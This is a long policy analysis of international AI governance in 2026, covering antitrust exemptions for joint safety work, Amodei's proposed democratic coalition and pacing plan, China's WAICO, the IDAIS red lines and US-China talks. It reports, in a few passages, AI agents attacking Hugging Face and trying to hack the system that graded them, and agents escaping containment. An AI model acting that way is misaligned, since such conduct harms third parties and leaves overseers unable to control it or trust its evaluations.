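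A bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would give firms an antitrust defense when they work together on six kinds of risk, including biological weapons and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. Firms could share information about these risks, help each other reduce them, and delay models together. They would have to prove good faith and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. Price fixing would remain illegal, according to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026), which lists Google among the bill's supporters. The Just Security authors advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral. Senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*,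 2026).

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many would welcome official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance letters often take months, but the Justice Department expedited them for medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate during the COVID-19 pandemic, as ProMarket notes. Guidance would probably be enough for firms to exchange jailbreaks. It would help less with a joint slowdown, because a statement from federal agencies does not prevent private lawsuits like the one in September.

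Other obstacles would remain even if Congress passed the bill. Joint work on unreleased models exposes trade secrets. Information that a firm volunteers could later be used against it in court or by a regulator. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the FMF's director asks for clarity about when the government might have to make such information public. Sharing also creates a security risk, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to a thief, and the forum considers some of its materials too sensitive to publish.

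### Who writes the rules

Many people suspect that large AI firms want safety rules that suit themselves. In September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that firms asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

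The suspicion also applies to a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese account by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the authority would decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round, and some people in the industry fear that they would have little say in standards that later applied to them. Both accounts draw on reporting by The Information.

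The firms can reply that they wanted government oversight first. Their original plan included it, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, and the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. In his essay, Amodei also asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. To explain why they need to act together, the firms can point to a July statement in which senior employees of several of them described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

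This is a good answer to the charge that the firms are avoiding oversight, but a weaker one to Ferguson, because a company can sincerely want a regulator and still benefit from rules modeled on what it already does. Even the FMF's narrower exchange gives its members an advantage, because they can fix a flaw before smaller competitors know about it.

### Between American and Chinese firms

The Seoul commitments include both American and Chinese firms, since Zhipu signed them. Chinese engineers can also read anything that American firms publish, including more than a dozen FMF briefs on subjects such as evaluating models in several languages. The FMF's private channel and CAISI's testing agreements don't include Chinese firms. American and British testers have examined Chinese models such as Kimi K3, but this doesn't give the developers a way to warn the testers of a flaw.

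American law may make it harder to build a private channel to China. Meserole asked Congress for guidance on both export control and antitrust law, because both affect what firms can share. The July bill lists China among four "covered nations" and includes distillation by them among the risks that American firms could fight together. If Google's engineers wanted to warn Moonshot about their biological-weapons jailbreak, they would have no established channel, and publishing the details would also inform anyone who wanted to use it.

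## A coalition of democracies led by the United States

Some advocates of international AI rules think governments should leave China out, at least at first. In the most developed version of this plan, democracies led by the United States agree on safety standards, share advanced chips with each other, deny them to China, and admit other countries once they accept the standards.

### The case for starting with democracies

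Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the argument most fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026. Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. If a data center could do the work of 100 million geniuses, he writes, a government could put 10 million of them on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. He compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, so he cares who leads in AI as well as how carefully they build it.

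Advocates expect democracies to agree faster because their laws already have a lot in common. Amodei argues that compatible standards would reduce the burden on companies and let regulators learn from each other how to measure risks. The joint tests offer some support for this, since the American, British and Singaporean institutes could swap code to explain their conflicting scores. The political record is less encouraging because the G7's code of conduct for developers is still voluntary.

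The strongest argument for a coalition of democracies is probably secrecy. Because a leaked test can help criminals, a government will want to share its most sensitive tests only with partners that can protect them. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have exchanged intelligence for decades through Five Eyes, and they have rules for handling each other's classified material. Amodei wants intelligence and law enforcement agencies in the coalition to work together more closely against threats such as terrorists who use AI to build biological weapons. However, this advantage shrinks as the coalition grows, because secrets are harder to keep among thirty governments than among five, and countries such as Japan and Germany are outside Five Eyes.

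The coalition could also control most of the supply of advanced chips. American firms design the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Amodei wants members to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. He attributes much of America's lead over China to export controls, which are legal limits on selling or renting technology abroad.

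Access to chips would also give other countries a reason to accept the coalition's safety standards. Amodei would start with democracies, then admit less like-minded countries that meet the standards in exchange for the benefits of membership, and ideally end with the whole world. The OECD's AI principles are a modest precedent, since China accepted a version of them through the G20, but accepting inspections designed by a rival would be a much bigger step.

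The case for exclusion also rests on what China might do as a member. Its delegates could delay the rules or weaken them, and its testers could learn how Western institutes draw out dangerous abilities from AI models. Its government could also gain a reputation for responsibility without changing what Chinese laboratories do, and outsiders would struggle to notice because China has no independent courts or free press to expose a broken promise. In 2023, the year Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit, the London venture capital firm Air Street Capital argued for excluding it. Air Street invests in Western AI start-ups, which could benefit from rules written without their Chinese competitors.

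These are good reasons to keep China out of the most sensitive work, but weaker reasons to keep it out of everything. The coalition's rules would not bind Chinese developers, and people in member countries could still download Chinese open-weight models.

Analysts also disagree about how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because governments tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese firms from distilling American models. In the other, governments failed to act and China is competitive near the frontier. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why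 manufacturing, energy and alliances would suddenly matter so much less.

### The lunch in Évian

Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put the idea to the G7's leaders on 17 June 2026, at a closed-door lunch on the last day of the summit in Évian, France. President Trump was there, along with about a dozen technology executives. Two people with knowledge of the discussion told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis had called for an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. One of them said Amodei had proposed three areas for cooperation:

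- structured access to frontier models
- trade in chips and critical components that excludes China
- work against the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to CNBC's sources. His office did not immediately comment. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed something looser, an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. OpenAI's description of the forum, as The Next Web quotes it, does not mention excluding anyone.

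The lunch produced no binding commitments. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said the G7 would create a platform for "a couple of democracies to define standards", according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Brookings advised the G7 to accept the executives' offer on standards only if it was changed to let governments and civil society help write the standards and to make them enforceable.

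The timing was awkward for anyone proposing American leadership. Five days earlier, the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic complied by switching both off worldwide, so customers in allied countries lost access too. Canada and Europe were already trying to depend less on American technology, and the episode increased their fear of an American "kill switch", as PYMNTS notes, citing Euronews. When Carney reportedly agreed, his government was also preparing for the possibility that Washington might cut it off. An arrangement on structured access could ease that fear if it guaranteed allies continued service, but the leaders made no such arrangement in Évian.

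### What Amodei asked for in September and November

Amodei's later essays add a plan for slowing AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gives is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which has sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. The other is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

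His plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company follows its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
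- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Pacing in this sense does not mean halting training. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

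In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation for the domestic part of the plan. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a mechanism for pacing the whole frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that a government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. Amodei earlier suggested limiting the computing power that companies use for research into new capabilities, but he now prefers to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. According to Parekh, Amodei also intends the principles for laws outside the United States, so they could serve as a template for a coalition.

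Amodei proposes both restricting China's access to AI technology and cooperating with China on safety. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his September essay asked Washington to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese use of data centers abroad. His November essay calls for coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November essay also backs three bills to tighten the controls.

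The size of the American lead helps explain this combination. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He would like to gain a year or two, but the lead over China in public models is three to seven months, depending on the measure. Unreleased American models may be further ahead, and a slowdown would lose less time than a full stop. Even so, a slowdown long enough to be useful could use up most of the lead unless China also slows down. Chip restrictions are one way to slow China without its consent.

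But these restrictions also give Beijing a reason to refuse a deal on pacing. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement. Such a threat works only if Washington is willing to hold back once China agrees. Amodei wants to keep the restrictions while the two countries cooperate, which leaves Washington with less to offer.

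### Pax Silica, a coalition about supply chains

The United States already leads an AI coalition, but that coalition deals with supply chains rather than the safety of models. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure what AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Ten countries signed its *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity* in November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

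Pax Silica aims to stop the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Its members don't use it to compare test results or agree on when a model is too dangerous to release. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and asks how the members will pay for and monitor both.

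Pax Silica also includes countries that are not democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies, and both have money and energy to offer. Canada did not sign the declaration, although Carney had reportedly accepted American leadership in June. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, are also not among the ten countries that signed, so the declaration alone does not give its signatories control of the chip supply.

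Not everyone in partner countries welcomes the arrangement. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicizing the supply chain.

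Six of the ten signatories also belong to the network of AI safety institutes: the United States, Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These six could make access to chips depend on safety testing, as Amodei's coalition would. So far, though, the United States has found partners more easily for controlling technology than for binding safety rules.

### Containment, as Beijing sees it

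China's government rejected Amodei's plan within two days of the September essay. The commerce ministry called it proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry also objected. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation.

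Beijing has good grounds for this reading. In the June essay, Amodei wrote that the coalition would put democracies in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. Western readers noticed this too, and The Decoder compared the essay to a Cold War playbook.

Supporters can reply that China would be free to join once it met the standards, and that hostility has not prevented all cooperation. Beijing's criticism came shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, where the two governments took steps toward the incident hotline. The offer of membership may mean little to Beijing, however, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which the Communist Party would probably see as a demand to change how it governs. The hotline is better evidence for the supporters' case, but it would be a much smaller concession for China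 than slowing its laboratories.

### Whether Washington wants the rules

An American-led coalition also needs a US government that wants safety rules. Trump played down the September calls for regulation and pointed to America's lead over China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026), and his administration has rejected global AI rules more generally. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals drew little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. If Washington led the coalition without adopting such rules at home, its partners would either write the standards themselves or do without them. The EU already has its own law and does not need American leadership to enforce it.

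The administration has backed some measures, including the hotline, voluntary testing and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives signed and which recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Parekh notes that any bill would still need Trump's signature. For now, other governments would be relying on American promises that a company or a president could withdraw.

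### Whose interests the rules serve

Anthropic, Amodei's company, would benefit from much of what he proposes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

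One reply is that support for pacing extends well beyond one chief executive. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement from AI company employees, 1,386 signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Many of them probably own shares in their companies, so they have a stake in the outcome, but a slowdown could also cost them money. Anthropic has accepted some disadvantages itself by admitting outside evaluators and waiting before it uses new models to build others.

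This defense works better for the safety rules than for the chip restrictions. Capability thresholds and embedded evaluators would constrain Anthropic as much as its competitors, while a ban on selling chips to China would mainly hurt its competitors. Opponents of the ban have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, has opposed Amodei on China all year. A government could accept Amodei's safety proposals and still want independent evidence before adopting his chip policy.

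## A global arrangement with China as a full member

China's government wants global rules that every state helps to write from the start, with the United Nations in the lead, which is nearly the reverse of Amodei's plan. A group of prominent scientists from China and the West also wants China included, because it thinks a rule that covers only one of the two leading developers would leave most of the danger in place. But Beijing mainly defends every country's right to develop AI, while the scientists want limits on how anyone develops it.

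### Beijing's case

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It is a short list of principles with no legal force. The initiative supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping them under human control. It also affirms an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and calls for talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and measures that disrupt the supply chain. The United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips the day before the announcement.

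The argument for a global arrangement is that a few rich countries have no right to make rules for a technology that will change everyone's economy. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not a solo by one country, according to *From solo to symphony* (2026). The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the same event that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

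This complaint is fair for some closed groups but not all. Nobody outside the G7 loses much if its members agree on how to test their own companies' models. The complaint is stronger against a group that withholds chips from other countries until they accept standards they had no part in writing, which is how Amodei's coalition would work. When Amodei renewed his proposal in September, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused its supporters of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) takes the rebuke as a sign that Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set the standards.

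Universal membership has its own weakness, because the members may want to talk about different things. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither position had much to do with how to test a dangerous model.

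### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also started its own organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat, according to Fudan University. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said at the time that WAICO would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government.

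Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India or any OECD member. Kenya is the only listed member that also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes.

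By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China's legislature voted on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). WAICO is not yet fully operational.

The agreement creates a Council, in which the members make decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present for a Council meeting, and they try to reach consensus. If every effort to do so fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt a decision (Magliveras, 2026). Once all 38 countries have ratified, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 votes, fewer than half the membership, could be enough to adopt a decision. China has no veto, but it will have more influence than its single vote gives it, because it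 proposed the organization, hosts it and is the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier.

WAICO has three tasks, according to 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report from Chinese state television. The priority is helping developing countries build their own AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. WAICO will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work. Members will share best practices. The three tasks do not include the guidelines that Ma put first in 2025. The report also says membership will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development.

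That promise probably helped to attract members, but it makes WAICO poorly suited to addressing frontier risks. A ministry in Zambia could get trained staff and cheap models from it, though nothing in its three tasks would let WAICO examine a model from Moonshot or Alibaba before release. WAICO asks little of Chinese developers, and because it has no American members, it leaves out American developers just as an American-led coalition would leave out Chinese ones.

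WAICO is also in some tension with Beijing's principle that the UN should lead. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Caixin Global (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system. Beijing can answer that WAICO, unlike the G7, is open to any state. It could also point out that Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

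### The scientists' case

The scientists who want China included are less concerned with fairness than with binding all the companies that could release a dangerous model. If the United States and its allies agreed not to release any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, a Chinese company outside the agreement could soon release one, because Chinese companies are only months behind. If its weights were open, people could download it even in the countries that had made the agreement. A rule that bound only China would leave the same gap, because companies elsewhere could release such models.

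Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings, have developed this case since 2023. IDAIS is a Track 2 dialogue, meaning that scholars, former officials or scientists take part without formally representing their governments. Its leading figures include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor.

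The first meeting, at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, called for governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. The participants also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing the following March, they agreed on five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
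- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- None should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

The later meetings dealt more with how to enforce such limits. In Venice in September 2024, the participants proposed that national AI safety authorities agree on incident reporting, "tripwires" that would trigger a response, and emergency plans. Developers would have to make a strong case that a highly capable model was safe before deploying it. The group also wanted research into how states could check each other's claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, it called for an international body in which safety authorities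 would share information about risks and work toward common tests.

The IDAIS red lines are much more demanding than anything in WAICO's program, and Chinese scientists signed them. However, IDAIS brings together people who already worry about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Beijing or Washington would accept. The participants can advise their governments but cannot commit them. Some of the red lines are also vague, so two governments could both reject AI that "unduly" gains power and still disagree about which cases qualify.

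The red line on cyberattacks has become a practical question since 2024. In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated attacks without human direction (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He said the Council, where China and the United States both have permanent seats, faced a threat that none of its members would choose. This does not establish that the damage would fall on both countries, but the American agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face would have been as much a concern under the Beijing red lines as Chinese agents. The following month, around 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

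### The quarrel over Bletchley

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government invited China to the first AI summit, which Britain organized in 2023, and several politicians in his Conservative Party objected. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that Britain should work with its allies instead. The invitation was harder to defend because newspapers had revealed in September that police had arrested a researcher in Parliament on suspicion of spying for China. Sunak defended it in a speech a few days before the summit, saying that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

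China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were also on the list of participants. In the opening session, Wu repeated the main point of Xi's initiative, that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration.

China played a much smaller part in the summit's second day. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions among like-minded countries. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, backed the statement on testing that came out of that day's discussions.

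Neither side's predictions fully came true. China stayed outside the joint testing that followed, but it took part in the International AI Safety Report and the later summits. No sensitive methods are known to have leaked from Bletchley, which is unsurprising because Britain kept the sensitive work out of the sessions China attended. The opponents could say that China gained respectability by signing a declaration that imposed no obligations, but the same was true of every other country that signed.

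Bletchley is therefore a good precedent for inviting China to a general discussion while a smaller group works on tests, but a poor one for full membership, which Britain never offered.

### What Beijing wants from the rules

A common objection to full membership is that China would use it to gain influence and customers. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets standards keeps its technological lead and gives its companies an edge abroad. Chinese rules specify what data developers may use, what a model may generate, and what registration and review a company must complete before offering a service. If a developing country copied those rules, a Chinese company would already comply, while an American one would face extra costs and might have to decide whether to censor its model.

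Wong and Fedasiuk also think China means something different by safety. They write that its government has treated model safety first as a matter of protecting the regime. A think tank under the industry ministry has an AI safety benchmark that includes "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty. A model could lose points for what it wrote about Taiwan, which has nothing to do with whether it could help build a weapon.

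Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, takes a similar view of China's aims but is more doubtful that China will achieve them. In Basu's view, China used to gain influence mainly by exporting equipment such as 5G networks, and now it also tries to shape the norms that countries accept. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI, development and national sovereignty, and China co-chairs a group of some 80 countries and UN bodies on building AI capacity. Basu expects Beijing to use WAICO to form a common position among its members and then take that position to the UN.

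According to Basu, developing countries have not fully adopted this vision. They take Chinese products and training but remain open to working with Europe and the United States, and many also value human rights safeguards. Basu wrote in May 2026 that they had not backed the new institutions Beijing proposed. That is now partly out of date, because dozens have joined WAICO, but WAICO demands so little of its members that they can still work with others. Kenya tests models alongside the American and British institutes, and Brazil endorsed the G20's version of the OECD principles.

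None of these authors concludes that the United States should avoid global bodies. Wong and Fedasiuk suggest that China's engagement may be mostly for show, but they still want Washington to take part and defend its interests. Basu notes that American cuts to cyber diplomacy have made room for Beijing. The United States also has commercial aims. At the New Delhi summit, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," meaning everything from chips to models.

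Agreements based on self-interest can still be worthwhile. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer of those chemicals, had endorsed international limits the year before, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The ozone layer is now recovering. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Self-interest can even make a government more reliable, because it remains after goodwill fades.

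China's incentive to comply with a safety agreement depends on why it joins. If Beijing fears a cyberattack by an uncontrolled model, it benefits only as long as the parties keep to the agreement. If it mainly wants prestige, it gets most of the benefit on the day it signs and has less reason to comply afterwards. Its motives are probably mixed, so other countries would do better to focus on the agreement's terms. They could make benefits such as access to shared test results depend on continued compliance, and reject any clause that treats political speech as a safety risk.

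### What an equal role would mean

Equality could mean that China has the same standing as every other country or the same standing as the United States. Chinese officials usually speak of the first kind. The General Assembly works this way, with one vote for each state, and so does WAICO. In the Security Council, by contrast, China and the United States each have a veto and most countries don't have a seat.

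The voting rule matters for AI because few countries have frontier developers. If 190 governments could outvote the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, neither would be likely to accept binding limits. If both had a veto, either could block a rule that hurt its own companies. A narrower compromise would let the other members adopt guidance by majority vote but require both powers to consent to limits on training or releasing models. Smaller countries might reasonably object that this is another exclusive group that now includes China.

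With an equal say over the agenda, each side could raise subjects the other would rather avoid. China would almost certainly raise American chip controls, which it considers a barrier to equal development. The United States could raise the release of powerful open-weight models, an area where Chinese companies are ahead. If either government could block a subject, the talks might cover little beyond training courses and general principles. Alternating chairs would help, as long as the chair could not remove a subject the other side had proposed.

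China already has an equal vote in an important committee that writes technical standards for AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC run the committee jointly, and each participating country's standards organization has one vote. The American organization provides the secretariat. Western countries have accepted this arrangement for years, though the standards are voluntary and cover subjects such as how a company should manage AI, and members can take part without revealing secrets.

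Common tests of dangerous abilities would require more. For a test of the cyberattack red line, Chinese and American experts would have to agree on the tasks, the scoring and the level that counts as too dangerous. Each side would then expect to see results from the other's models. Access is currently unequal, because British and American testers can run many Chinese models freely, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China. If equal access meant letting Chinese testers examine unreleased American models, the US government would almost certainly refuse. Each country could instead run the agreed test on its own models and report the result, but the other would have to trust that result or find a way to verify it.

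## Direct talks between Washington and Beijing without global rules

The Trump administration opposes global AI rules. It prefers to deal with Beijing directly on a few dangers that both governments recognize, and to compete on everything else. The 2026 talks have produced a regular dialogue, at least formally, and a plan for an incident channel through which each government would warn the other of a serious AI failure or attack.

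### The case against global rules

Global rules would set back the leading country the most. A three-month delay before each release could use up most of the American lead, while a country without a frontier developer would lose nothing and could easily vote for a six-month delay. At the November talks in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Before the September summit, he had posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argued that he and his existing powers over the industry could keep the dangers in check, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).

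The administration also thinks global bodies would give rivals influence over American technology. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that such bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected international bodies' attempts to take central control of AI. In bodies where each state has one vote, China could gather support from countries that rely on its cheap models and training. American voters also can't replace an international committee whose AI policy fails, as they can a president.

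Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, sees the American lead in AI as a source of safety and bargaining power. In May he said he didn't think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November he called the lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

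A narrow channel needs much less agreement than a treaty. The two governments can agree that criminals should not have the most capable hacking models without settling their differences over censorship or human rights. Semafor reported that Bessent gave keeping such models from criminals as the aim of the talks in May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly supported putting AI on the leaders' agenda because Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Two governments can also move faster than 190. Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks in May and to create the incident channel in September.

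The argument about cost is strong against a rule that slows only American companies, but much weaker if the rule slows Chinese companies equally. The argument that America's lead keeps Americans safe has a bigger problem, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were American. A lead may help defend against a rival's models, but it does not stop a company's own models from escaping.

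The administration also does not object to all global standards. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". Other governments could reasonably complain that they would have little say in those standards, which is the same fear Washington has about the UN's.

### Geneva and Lima in 2024

The Biden administration held the first official US-China talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to them at a meeting in California six months earlier. Washington described the talks as "candid and constructive" and Beijing as "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. At the talks, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American technology restrictions.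 Both sides said they wanted to continue, but they held no second round before Biden left office.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), policy analysts MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the make-up of the delegations for the stall in Geneva. They want each side to send both senior officials and technical experts. Officials who can speak for the president may not know why a model behaves differently during a test, and engineers who do know lack the authority to make commitments.

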